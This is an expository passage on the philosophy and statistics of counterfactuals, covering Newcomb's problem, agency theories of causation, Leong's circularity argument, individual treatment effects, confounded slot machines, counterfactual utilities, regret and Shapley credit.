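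Newcomb's problem is harder, because people disagree about what to hold fixed. Suppose we have only two rules:

- Hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't influence.
- The choice influences something if that thing would have been different had the choice been different.

Someone who assumes that the choice doesn't influence box B will hold its contents fixed and find that they wouldn't have been different, which confirms her assumption. Someone who assumes the opposite, and expects the predictor to be right, will let the contents vary with the choice and find that they would have been different, which also confirms the starting assumption. Both people follow the two rules, so the rules alone don't make the counterfactual well defined.

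A structural model specifies whether the act affects the prediction by including or omitting an arrow from the act to the prediction. Sjölander omits the arrow because the prediction comes before the act. This reason doesn't rely on another counterfactual, so it avoids the circularity, although someone who believes in backward causation could reject it.

### Learning about causes by acting

Another way to avoid the circularity is to start with human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory* describes the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's view that to say p causes q is to say that I could bring about q if I could do p. The obvious objection is that "doing" and "bringing about" are already causal ideas.

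The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price defended a similar theory in 1993 by comparing causation with colour. A child can learn what "looks red" means by seeing red things, without first having a definition of "red". They argued that everyone similarly has direct experience, from an early age, of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. This experience gives people the idea of bringing something about before they have a general concept of causation.

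Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, thinks this answer works but would rather not need it. He now wants to explain how creatures like us came to talk about causes and what we use such talk for, rather than to define causation. The theorist can use causal terms to describe early humans pushing and pulling things, as long as the early humans didn't need those terms to start. He concedes that the circle would defeat a different project, which tried to say what a world must contain for there to be any causation, because agency is itself a kind of causation.

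Gijsbers and de Bruin (2014), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, discuss the same difficulty in the work of James Woodward, who explains causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. They say this makes it mysterious how anyone could acquire their first piece of causal knowledge, if they needed some already, though it doesn't show that his analysis is wrong. They propose deriving Woodward's notion of causation from a more primitive one based on agency.

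These accounts make it plausible that a child could learn about causes without already knowing about them. But they don't explain what to hold fixed in Newcomb's problem, because people don't learn to bring things about by practising with predictors.

### Causation from the chooser's point of view

An earlier paper, Price's *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), does apply this kind of theory to Newcomb's problem. It begins with Lewis's view that nothing deserves to be called the chance of rain unless knowing it should affect how strongly we expect rain. Price similarly says that nothing deserves to be called causation unless knowing about it should affect how we choose.

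He therefore proposes that B causally depends on A if an expert adviser, thinking from the position of someone deciding whether to do A, would take

P(B | A) ≠ P(B)

In a sufficiently supernatural version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice remains good evidence about what is in box B even while she is making it. Price's proposal implies that the contents then depend causally on her choice, even though the predictor filled the box beforehand. "If I had taken both, I would have got only $1,000" is then an ordinary causal counterfactual, and CDT and EDT both recommend taking only B.

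This seems to imply that declining a cigarette could cause someone not to have the smoking lesion. Price denies this, arguing that a deliberating person should ignore any correlation that would disappear if her act were chosen at random. People assigned at random to smoke would have the lesion no more often than anyone else, so smoking is not evidence of the lesion from the chooser's point of view.

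The same test applies to the predictor. If she could foresee even random choices, people whom the device told to take only B would get rich. But Price expects more realistic predictors to fail at this, and his test then favours taking both boxes. This will disappoint many one-boxers, since a predictor might be excellent at following people's reasoning and very bad at predicting random choices. People who reason their way to taking only B would still get rich, but Price's test would not count this correlation.

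His test also relies on a counterfactual, namely what would happen if a random device did the choosing. But an experimenter can investigate this counterfactual by using such a device. Unlike with the two rules above, the answer then doesn't depend on what we initially assumed about the influence of the choice.

Price also reports Terence Horgan's argument that defenders of two-boxing justify their choice with circular reasoning. A defender says she took both boxes because she would have been $1,000 poorer if she had taken only B. She says she held the contents of B fixed in that counterfactual because her choice couldn't influence them. If asked why influence should matter more than evidence, she is likely to repeat that ignoring influence would have cost her $1,000.

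The charge of circularity seems fair, but her counterfactual is still well defined, because it has a definite answer once she has drawn her causal diagram. She just has no reason to act on that answer that would persuade someone who prefers a different counterfactual. Her opponent may have the same problem, because an EDT agent who points to the expected payoff of taking only B is also appealing to the standard in dispute.

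### Choosing by a belief about the choice

In Sjölander's version of EDT, an agent compares the average utility of the people who do each act, so her choice seems to depend on averages that don't exist until people have chosen. He calls this a "touch of circularity".

He replies that we must distinguish the average from the agent's belief about it. She holds the belief before she acts, and it helps cause her act. Once everyone has acted, the real average may match what they believed. So the belief influences the facts, and not the other way round.

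This removes the paradox about timing, but the choices a belief leads to can still make it false. In the population from the smoking example, smokers had an average utility of −40 and non-smokers −20. Suppose everyone learns these figures, believes that they apply to themselves, and follows EDT. Then all the smokers quit. The non-smokers now include everyone with the lesion who used to smoke, so their average falls to −35. No smokers are left, so E(U | smoking) is undefined on the usual definition.

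People could correct their estimate for abstaining to −35 and still believe that smoking would bring −40. They would still abstain, and would see nothing to contradict their beliefs. Suppose instead they had started out believing that smoking would bring −25 and abstaining −35. They would all have smoked and found that their average was indeed −25. With no non-smokers to compare themselves with, they too would have seen nothing to contradict their beliefs.

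The agent that takes the $5 because of a spurious proof is an extreme case, since its belief causes the act that makes the belief true. In less extreme cases, the circularity mostly limits people's evidence about the act they avoid. An experimenter could correct the belief that smoking brings −40 by making a random sample of people smoke. On the figures used here, they would average −25.

### Leong's argument

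Chris Leong, who proposed erasing some of what an agent knows about herself, thinks that counterfactuals make sense only to someone who already uses them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours. Leong finds this absurd and concludes that counterfactuals are at least partly a human construction. They are either an unavoidable part of how we make sense of the world or a somewhat arbitrary system that we adopted to find our way around it.
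2. If they are unavoidable, we can understand them only from the inside, by using them and describing what we find.
3. If we adopted them, we justify our system by imagining that we used various others and asking which would work well in a wide range of circumstances. This uses counterfactuals twice, once to imagine the other systems and once to imagine the other circumstances.
4. Either way, we can't explain counterfactuals without already having the idea of them.

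Leong doesn't conclude that we should give up counterfactuals. He thinks any chain of reasons either ends in a claim that has no reason behind it or eventually returns to a claim it has already used. If the alternative is no justification at all, a circular one may not be so bad.

One reader objected that the first step leaves out more moderate kinds of realism. This is a good objection, because someone can deny that other worlds exist and still think that the causal structure of this one makes some counterfactuals true. Schaffer, for example, uses Lewis's closest worlds without taking a position on what possible worlds are.

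Another objection is that using counterfactuals to justify a practice is different from needing them to understand it. Leong anticipated this, and answers that someone could manipulate the symbols without having the concept of a counterfactual, but wouldn't understand what she was doing. Even an instruction like "if you are given this string of symbols, do that" seems to him to rely on the concept. This second point is less convincing, because a calculator follows such instructions, and a person can follow them one at a time without thinking about what she would have done with a different string.

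Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't make particular counterfactuals ill defined. Someone who can't justify structural models can still use one to work out that red wine would have matched the beef. The circularity affects how confident she can be that a structural model was the right tool.

### The prize and the replies

On 1 January 2022, Leong offered $1,000 on LessWrong for the best post that engaged with his claim, and another $100 for the best short piece. Several readers thought others had already solved the problem. One entrant argued that a clear explanation of how to calculate counterfactuals would remove the circularity, because we can build them from two simpler operations, prediction and intervention.

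This is a good answer to someone who thinks the calculation is circular, but Leong asked how to justify one method of calculation over another. He considers Pearl's method insufficient because it is closely tied to CDT, which many people on LessWrong reject over Newcomb's problem. He mentions FDT as an alternative, but it still lacks a way to construct its logical counterfactuals.

A commenter in a related discussion argued that prediction doesn't depend on counterfactuals, since both use the same mechanism. It computes the output for a given input, whether the input describes something that will happen or something that might have happened. On this view, anyone who can predict the weather can already work out how wet the garden would have been if it had rained yesterday.

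That seems plausible for rain, but for choices someone still has to specify which calculation the mechanism should perform, even if the mechanism is neutral between past and future. Given the input "she smokes", it returns −40 if it treats the input as an observation about the earlier population, and −25 if it treats it as an intervention.

Another reader thought Leong's circle was an instance of the problem of the criterion, an old puzzle about knowledge in general. To tell which beliefs are true, we need a reliable method, but to tell which methods are reliable, we seem to need some true beliefs to check them against. If this reader is right, the circle is no more reason to distrust counterfactuals than to distrust memory or eyesight.

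The prize went to *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, by the LessWrong user tailcalled, who argues that causality is real but that we make up counterfactuals. The universe seems to have started in a highly ordered state and become more disordered since, as we would expect if earlier states produced later ones. If the universe had instead started from its final state and run backwards, almost no final state would have led to such an ordered beginning. On this account, counterfactuals are altered copies of the real causal system that we find convenient for asking questions about it, so any circularity would be in our models and not in the world.

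The essay also tries to justify causal reasoning in a less circular way. Suppose someone is about to run an AI program and can choose between two versions. They behave identically except that one follows CDT in more of its decisions. In those decisions it picks the act with the best expected effects, so running it has better expected results. The proof assumes that

- the program affects the world only through its outputs
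- it has unlimited computing power
- the person choosing cares only about the consequences of running it

Tailcalled accepts that none of these is realistic. For example, if the code is on a public website, others can read it and predict what the program will do, and CDT may then do badly.

The person choosing the program still has to ask what would happen if she ran the other one. So the proof uses one counterfactual, about which program to run, to justify the many counterfactuals the program will use. A commenter objected that judging whether one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory.

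To avoid this, tailcalled turns to evolution, which doesn't depend on imagined alternatives. It produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and some reproduce more than others. We can then say that agents who reason causally *do* reproduce more and become more common, instead of saying that agents *would* do better if they reasoned causally. This claim is about what actually happens, and it would be true even if their reasoning were only a side effect of whatever made them reproduce more. But tailcalled finds it more illuminating to say that causal reasoning helped them, and admits that this may bring back some of the circularity.

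The evolutionary story reasonably explains why people think about causes at all. It is weaker as a defence of CDT, because our ancestors also lived among others who tried to predict them. Someone whose companions could tell that he would break a promise might have lost more than he gained by breaking it. Selection could therefore have favoured people who keep promises even when breaking one would bring them more from then on, which is roughly the situation in which CDT and its rivals disagree.

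### Using one theory to reach another

In July 2022, Leong described some progress in *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*. He had read a post by Stephen Casper, who thinks that questions in decision theory are really about which source code an agent should run. Casper imagines someone outside the universe who uses CDT to choose the code for an agent inside it, and argues that this person would choose code that follows FDT.

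The argument looks self-defeating, because it is odd to trust CDT's recommendation if CDT is mistaken. Leong instead sees the argument as a step towards reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until they fit together. We have to start reasoning from some theory, and that theory may give us reasons to replace it.

This is a sensible way to proceed, but starting from CDT doesn't always lead to FDT. Like Sjölander's policy-maker, the outsider has no reason to favour taking only B unless the choice of code can still affect the prediction. Someone who starts from CDT could therefore settle on a theory that cooperates with predictors only when adopting it could still influence their predictions.

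Casper's argument also led Leong to notice what he calls an ontological shift. We naively think of several actions as really open to the agent, but in a deterministic universe only one of them can happen. A reader who responded to the prize made a related point about Pearl's models, which treat an action as a free choice when they cut it off from its causes. The agent also believes that she is a physical thing whose actions have causes, so she has to be careful to distinguish "my action" from "the action of the computer that runs me".

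If "I could have taken both boxes" belongs to the naive picture, we need to translate it into the deterministic picture, for example as a claim about an intervention or a different past. People can use reflective equilibrium to test each translation against their judgments about cases. But people who disagree about Newcomb's problem start with different judgments, so each could end up with a translation that supports their own.

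## What formal counterfactuals can show and what they are used for

The CounterfactuallyDoing operator, which replaces an agent with a program that makes a given choice, was an attempt to solve the fairly specific technical problem of how a program can prove things about its own output without running into Löb's theorem. When the subject of circularity came up, the operator's author thought counterfactuals were useful for solving that problem but was unsure about committing to any broader philosophical claim about them.

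This view is easy to defend, because if an agent with the operator takes the $10 bill, the operator has served its purpose, even if "what would happen if I took the $5" means something else. But by the same standard, its success with the two bills isn't evidence of what anyone should do in Newcomb's problem. The author suspected that a similar construction, building an agent that receives a different observation, would work for environmental counterfactuals, but had thought less about those.

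A formal definition can make a counterfactual supposition consistent and determine what follows from it. Checking whether the result is true of a real patient or slot machine requires data, and the data never include the outcome of the option that wasn't chosen.

### Average and individual effects

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider a disease from which 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients recover. The average effect of the treatment is the difference, 28 percentage points. A patient who wonders whether the treatment cured her is asking about something else, the individual effect:

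Y(1) − Y(0)

Here Y(1) is 1 if she would recover with the treatment and 0 if she wouldn't, and Y(0) is defined the same way for going without it. The individual effect is 1 if the treatment helps her, −1 if it harms her, and 0 if it makes no difference.

Nobody can observe this number, because a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Trying the other option later doesn't help much, since by then the patient may have recovered or died, or the disease may have changed.

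The recovery rates don't even determine how many patients the treatment helps. They fit both of these populations:

| | If the treatment harms nobody | If it harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 21% | 0% |
| Recover only with treatment | 28% | 49% |
| Recover only without treatment | 0% | 21% |
| Don't recover either way | 51% | 30% |

In both populations, 49% recover if everyone gets the treatment and 21% if nobody does. An experiment with a million patients would therefore give the same results in each. Dawid and Senn can infer only that the treatment helps between 28% and 49% of patients and harms between 0% and 21%.

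Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. Experiments identify the average effect, but usually not the share of people who benefit. There are exceptions, such as when nobody ever recovers without the treatment, so the treatment must have caused every recovery among treated patients. Individual effects can also be known when people fully understand the mechanism, as with the dinner guest's wine.

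Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides them into two equal groups. In the first, 98% recover with treatment and nobody recovers without it. In the second, nobody recovers with treatment and 42% recover without it. The overall rates are still 49% and 21%, but now we know that the treatment helps exactly 49% of patients and harms exactly 21%.

If a doctor can test her patients, she should treat only the first group, and 70% of her patients will recover. If she can't test a patient, she knows the exact chances of benefit and harm, but her decision is the same as before, because the chance of recovery is still 49% with treatment and 21% without. The blood test improves treatment because it shows which group a patient is in. Also knowing the share of patients who would have recovered only without treatment doesn't improve it further.

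Mueller and Pearl want doctors to judge treatments by the probabilities of benefit and harm. Dawid and Senn reply that this approach is "dangerously misguided". Their simplest argument is that choosing treatments by comparing recovery rates among similar patients leads to the most recoveries, so fewer patients will recover under a rule that gives different advice. This is correct if recoveries are all that matters, but people who worry about harm may not accept that they are.

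### Dawid's objection to theories of counterfactuals

Dawid has a more general complaint, which *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) summarises and answers. He distinguishes questions about the effects of causes, such as "Will aspirin cure my headache?", from questions about the causes of effects, such as "Was it the aspirin that cured my headache?" He thinks we can answer the first kind by considering interventions, and that counterfactuals are unnecessary there and may mislead us. The second kind does require counterfactuals, but no data can corroborate the answers, so he sees no point in developing a theory of such questions.

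Park and colleagues accept that nobody can check counterfactuals against the world without assumptions, and that counterfactuals are often irrelevant to questions about causes. But they think counterfactual reasoning is so fundamental to human thought that it deserves a precise mathematical theory.

Their theory assigns probabilities to pairs of events, one in the actual world and one in the imagined world. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in each. The four pairs of results might each have probability 1/4. Or the coin might always land the same way in both worlds, so that heads in both and tails in both each have probability 1/2. If the coin actually lands tails, the probability that it would have landed heads is 1/2 on the first assumption and 0 on the second. Tossing the coin more often won't show which assumption is right, because every toss happens in the actual world.

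In a longer example, a student skips a revision class and then fails the exam. Park and colleagues specify a table of probabilities for the two worlds, from which they calculate her chance of passing in the imagined one:

- about 18% if she again decides for herself whether to attend
- 20% if we suppose that she is seen attending
- about 24% if someone makes her attend

These are answers to three different questions, and a teacher considering making the class compulsory needs the last one. All three answers depend on numbers that Park and colleagues chose for the example. Their theory shows how to reason consistently from a table like this, but Dawid could accept that and still ask where a real teacher would get the table.

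*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) offers a compromise between Dawid and Pearl. It accepts Dawid's view that we shouldn't assume the world is deterministic, and generalises Pearl's models so that the answer to a counterfactual question can be a matter of chance.

### Going against one's inclination

In an example from Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, a gambler can estimate what she would win by choosing differently and make money from the answer. A casino has two slot machines. It has discovered that whether a gambler is drunk and whether a machine's lights are blinking together predict which machine the gambler will want to play. It builds machines that detect drunkenness and pay out less often on whichever machine attracts the gambler:

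| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sober | off | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| sober | blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| drunk | off | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| drunk | blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so inspectors pay random customers to play a machine chosen at random. Both machines pay out 30% of the time, so the casino passes. But customers who follow their inclinations win only 15% of the time on either machine.

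The machines are equally good in the inspectors' data and equally bad among ordinary customers, so a gambler who doesn't know how they work can't use either set of figures to choose between them. Her own inclination gives her the information she is missing. If she feels drawn to Machine 1, she should ask what people who feel drawn to Machine 1 would win on Machine 2.

She can work this out from the two sets of figures. Half of all customers feel drawn to each machine. Machine 2 pays out 30% of the time for customers in general and 15% of the time for those drawn to it. So it must pay out 45% of the time for those drawn to Machine 1, because the average of 15% and 45% is 30%. She should therefore play Machine 2, which triples her chance of winning without her learning anything about drink or lights. By the same reasoning, someone drawn to Machine 2 should play Machine 1.

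In symbols, the usual rule is to choose the act a with the highest E(Y | do(a)), the average result when an intervention imposes that act on everyone. Bareinboim and colleagues instead maximise

E(Y(a) | X = x)

where x is the act the agent is inclined to do and a is the act she finally does. They tested this in simulations of 1,000 plays, each repeated 1,000 times. A standard learning program that ignored its inclination won about 150 fewer times than the best possible strategy. A program that took its inclination into account fell short by about 11 wins, and one that also made use of the record of ordinary customers fell short by about 1.

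The arithmetic works when there are two machines and someone has also recorded the results of random play (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). With more machines, an experimenter can stop people just before they play, ask which machine they were going to choose, and then assign them a machine at random. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this counterfactual randomization and extends it to sequences of decisions.

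Dawid and Senn would say that none of this requires counterfactuals. They treat a person's intention as an ordinary fact about them, like their age. On this description, the gambler only compares how often people with her inclination win on each machine. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) similarly describes the method as an intervention that takes the inclination as an input. Both descriptions lead to the same 45%, which an experimenter can check. Nobody finds out whether a particular losing play on Machine 1 would have won on Machine 2, and the gambler doesn't need to know.

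The method resembles the tickle defence of EDT, in which a smoker notices her craving before deciding. Like that defence, it favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor relies only on an inclination the agent can notice.

This advice works only if the predictor doesn't foresee that she will think again. The casino has the same weakness, because its machines respond to her likely inclination, not her final choice. If gamblers began going against their inclinations, the casino could change the payouts, and the old figures would be useless.

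### Valuing what would have happened

A doctor who kills a patient with a new drug, when the patient would have lived without it, seems to have done something worse than a doctor who fails to save a dying patient. A decision rule that reflects this difference needs a counterfactual utility, which depends both on what happened and on what would have happened under the other options.

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show that such a rule can give strange advice. A man has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun that holds one bullet. He may switch to a seven-chamber gun, also with one bullet. Suppose that the results with the two guns are independent. There are then four possibilities:

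| | Would survive with seven chambers | Would die with seven chambers |
|---|---|---|
| **Would survive with six chambers** | 30/42 | 5/42 |
| **Would die with six chambers** | 6/42 | 1/42 |

Following the principle "first, do no harm", the rule gives switching a value of 0.5 if it saves his life and −1 if it kills him. Its expected value is

0.5 × 6/42 − 1 × 5/42 = −1/21

So he should keep the six-chamber gun, even though switching would cut his risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. Gelman and Mikhaeil say this makes no sense.

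They find another case with the same numbers less absurd. An antidote to a deadly snakebite fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails in the 1/7 who have a different condition. Changing antidotes would save more lives, but it would also kill particular people whom the old one would have saved. There are no such people in the case with the guns, because the result depends on how the cylinder happens to spin.

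Their solution is to first value each gun by the chance of surviving with it, then count losses twice as heavily as gains. Switching is now worth 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, so the man should switch.

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend the original kind of rule. They apply the numbers to a judge who can release people before trial or impose cash bail. Suppose 5/6 of people would avoid a new arrest if released, compared with 6/7 if given bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge who thinks it is especially bad for the state to cause harm by coercion might reasonably prefer release.

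They also answer the charge that counterfactual utilities are incoherent. Gelman and Mikhaeil said that these utilities violate the usual standard of coherence, which comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Under this standard, a person must be able to compare any two options, and her preferences must not form cycles. Her preference between two options must also not reverse when both are mixed with the same third option, or when probabilities change by a small enough amount.

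Koch and colleagues reply that such violations can occur only if we describe each option by its actual outcomes alone. If the description also includes what would have happened under the other options, a person's preferences meet the standard exactly when some counterfactual utility represents them. The proof applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to these longer descriptions.

The reply succeeds, but it shows only that someone can consistently think dying because of a switch is worse than dying for lack of one, even though she will be more likely to die. Koch and colleagues agree that a utility function can make sense in one setting but not in another, so their theorem doesn't determine which gun to choose.

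They have a further objection to Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution. The original rule applies to people who either live or die, and one can extend it to chances of survival in more than one way. Let y₀ be 1 if the man would survive with six chambers and 0 otherwise, and let y₁ be the same for seven. The value of switching is then

0.5(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁)

This agrees with the original rule in all four cases. But if we replace y₀ and y₁ with the chances of survival, 5/6 and 6/7, the result is −1/21 again.

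### Which of these utilities data can settle

The figure of −1/21 also depends on the assumption that the two results are independent. Let h be the probability that switching kills the man. Because the survival rates differ by 1/42, the probability that switching saves him must be h + 1/42. The value of switching is therefore

0.5(h + 1/42) − h = 1/84 − h/2

This is positive when h is less than 1/42. If everyone who would survive with six chambers would also survive with seven, h is 0 and the same rule recommends switching. Independence is a natural assumption for two separate spins, but it could easily be false for bail or a drug. No experiment that gives each person only one option can measure h.

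Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, avoid this problem by using additive utilities, which have a separate term for each option's outcome and no term that depends on two outcomes together. Calculating their expected value requires only the success rate of each option, which experiments can provide. Koch and Imai proved that these are the only counterfactual utilities whose expected values such data identify in every population. The roulette rule isn't additive, because being saved by a switch means both surviving with one gun and dying with the other.

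The counterfactual part of an additive utility can change what someone should do only when there are three or more options. With two, some ordinary utility always leads to the same choices. Suppose surgery cures 80% of patients, pills cure 60% and rest cures 40%. A doctor values a cure at 1, but subtracts 0.5 if she operates on someone whom pills would have cured. Surgery then scores 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 and pills score 0.6, so she prescribes pills. She can calculate these scores from the cure rates alone, without knowing which patients pills would have cured.

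This is a gain, but it excludes the utilities most people have in mind when they talk about doing no harm. To say that a treatment harmed someone, we have to compare what happened to that person with what would have happened to them without it.

### Learning from regret

People often think about what would have happened because they want to do better next time. In 2000, the organisational researchers Morris and Moore examined reports that professional pilots wrote after near-misses. The pilots described how things could have gone better and stated what they intended to do in future. For example, a pilot might think that he wouldn't have tried to land if he had understood the controller, and resolve to repeat every instruction back from now on.

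For this purpose, the pilot only needs a good reason to think that repeating instructions prevents misunderstandings. He doesn't need to be certain what would have happened that day. Perhaps he would have misheard the controller's confirmation as well. Nobody can check a claim about that single flight, but it can suggest the general claim, which an airline could test by comparing crews who repeat instructions with crews who don't.

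But the reports don't show whether the lessons pilots drew were good. People can easily learn the wrong thing from regret when luck is involved. The gambler who goes against her inclination still loses 55% of the time. After a loss, she might decide that she should have trusted her instincts and go back to following them, which wins only 15% of the time.

People also do not always think of the most useful alternative. Medvec and colleagues found in 1995 that Olympic silver medallists were less happy than bronze medallists when they learned their results. The usual explanation is that silver medallists imagine having won gold, while bronze medallists imagine having won no medal.

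People may also anticipate regret and choose so as to avoid it. Koch and colleagues use this to explain the Allais paradox. In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If people cared only about the money they received, and valued getting nothing at 0, the first preference would mean that $3,000 was worth more than 0.8 times as much as $4,000, and the second would mean that it was worth less.

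The two choices make sense together if people also care about what the other option would have paid. Koch and colleagues take a formula from the regret theorist David Bell, in which the value of an option is the money it pays, y, plus

1 − exp(−λ(y − z))

Here z is what the other option would have paid, and λ sets how strong the regret is. Missing out on money hurts more than gaining the same amount pleases. If the results of the options are independent and λ is at least 0.003, the formula predicts both choices. Choosing the certain $3,000 protects people from getting nothing when they could have had $3,000. In the second pair, both options can pay nothing, and the worst regret comes from getting nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000.

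This may be a good description of how people choose, but it doesn't follow that they should choose this way. Choosing this way also requires them to imagine a result they may never learn. Someone who takes the certain $3,000 might never find out whether the gamble would have paid.

### Dividing credit

According to *Counterfactual reasoning*, a wiki article on the EA Forum, which is for people who try to do as much good as possible, you rank an act by how good it is compared with the alternatives. One reason is replaceability, which means that if you don't do something useful, someone else might do it instead. A person who throws a rock at a window that is about to break anyway is replaceable in this sense.

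This is a sensible way to choose, but it can go wrong when several people want to know how much credit each deserves for a result. Suppose a village well needs one person to dig it and another to fit the pump, and nobody else can do either job. The finished well supplies 100 households. The digger can truthfully claim that without her, 100 households would have had no water, and the fitter can claim the same. Their claims add up to 200 households, although the well supplies only 100.

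The case of the two executioners is the opposite, since each can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died anyway. If blame depended on this counterfactual, neither executioner would deserve blame.

Nuño Sempere's 2019 forum post *Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals* favours another way to divide credit. A person's Shapley value is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the participants could join. For the well, whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds 100 households, so each gets credit for 50. Each executioner similarly gets half the responsibility for the death.

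If a second fitter had been willing to help, the three people could have joined the team in six different orders. The digger completes a working team in four of them and each fitter in one, so the digger gets credit for about 67 households and each fitter for about 17. The shares always add up to the total, but calculating them still requires counterfactuals about what each smaller group would have achieved.

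Shapley values can also lead to bad choices. Suppose the digger could instead work alone on a project that would supply 70 households, and the fitter has nothing else to do. The digger should stay, because leaving would reduce the total from 100 households to 70. Comparing those 70 households with her Shapley share of the well, which is only 50, would wrongly favour leaving.

If the fitter could also supply 70 households alone, both should leave, for a total of 140. But each of them, holding the other's choice fixed, would find that leaving reduces the total to 70. Each gets a correct answer to "what if I left?", but they also need to ask "what if we both left?"

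### Alternatives that someone could have carried out

People also use counterfactuals to decide whether someone is to blame, but a causal model can allow actions that weren't feasible. *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, 2026) gives the example of a person supervising an automated system. She stops the system if an alarm sounds in time for her to respond. Otherwise something bad happens. One day the alarm sounds too late, and she doesn't stop the system.

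Suppose a person had no time to stop a system and prevent a bad outcome. In a structural model, one can still intervene to set her response to "stops the system", which removes the equation that represents her lack of time. The bad outcome then doesn't happen, so it is true in the model that she would have prevented it if she had stopped the system. An investigator might wrongly conclude from this that she is to blame.

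Chakraborty and colleagues call this the intervention–feasibility gap. They keep the causal model but add information about what each person can do:

- which variables the person controls
- what she can observe
- what each action costs in time, money or other resources
- which conditions must hold before she can perform it, such as having permission

On this account, someone could have prevented an outcome only if, with the resources she had, she could have carried out a sequence of actions that would have prevented it. The supervisor had no such sequence available, so the investigator should instead ask why the alarm came so late. The answer might lead to a faster warning system.

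The same gap can make advice useless. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a different income or employment history. This can be true in the bank's model even if she can't make that change, so that it isn't an option for her, like raising the arm that Mary had strapped down.

Some outcomes require several people to cooperate, so Chakraborty and colleagues also allow sequences in which different people take different steps. If every action is free and always available, their account gives the same answers as an ordinary causal model. Otherwise, a feasible sequence can be hard to find. They prove that deciding whether one of limited length exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

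An investigator still has to decide which conditions to include. If the conditions covered everything that led the supervisor to act as she did, including her character and state of mind, a deterministic model would allow only the act she performed. Investigators normally include a locked door or a missing password, but not the supervisor's unwillingness to press the button.
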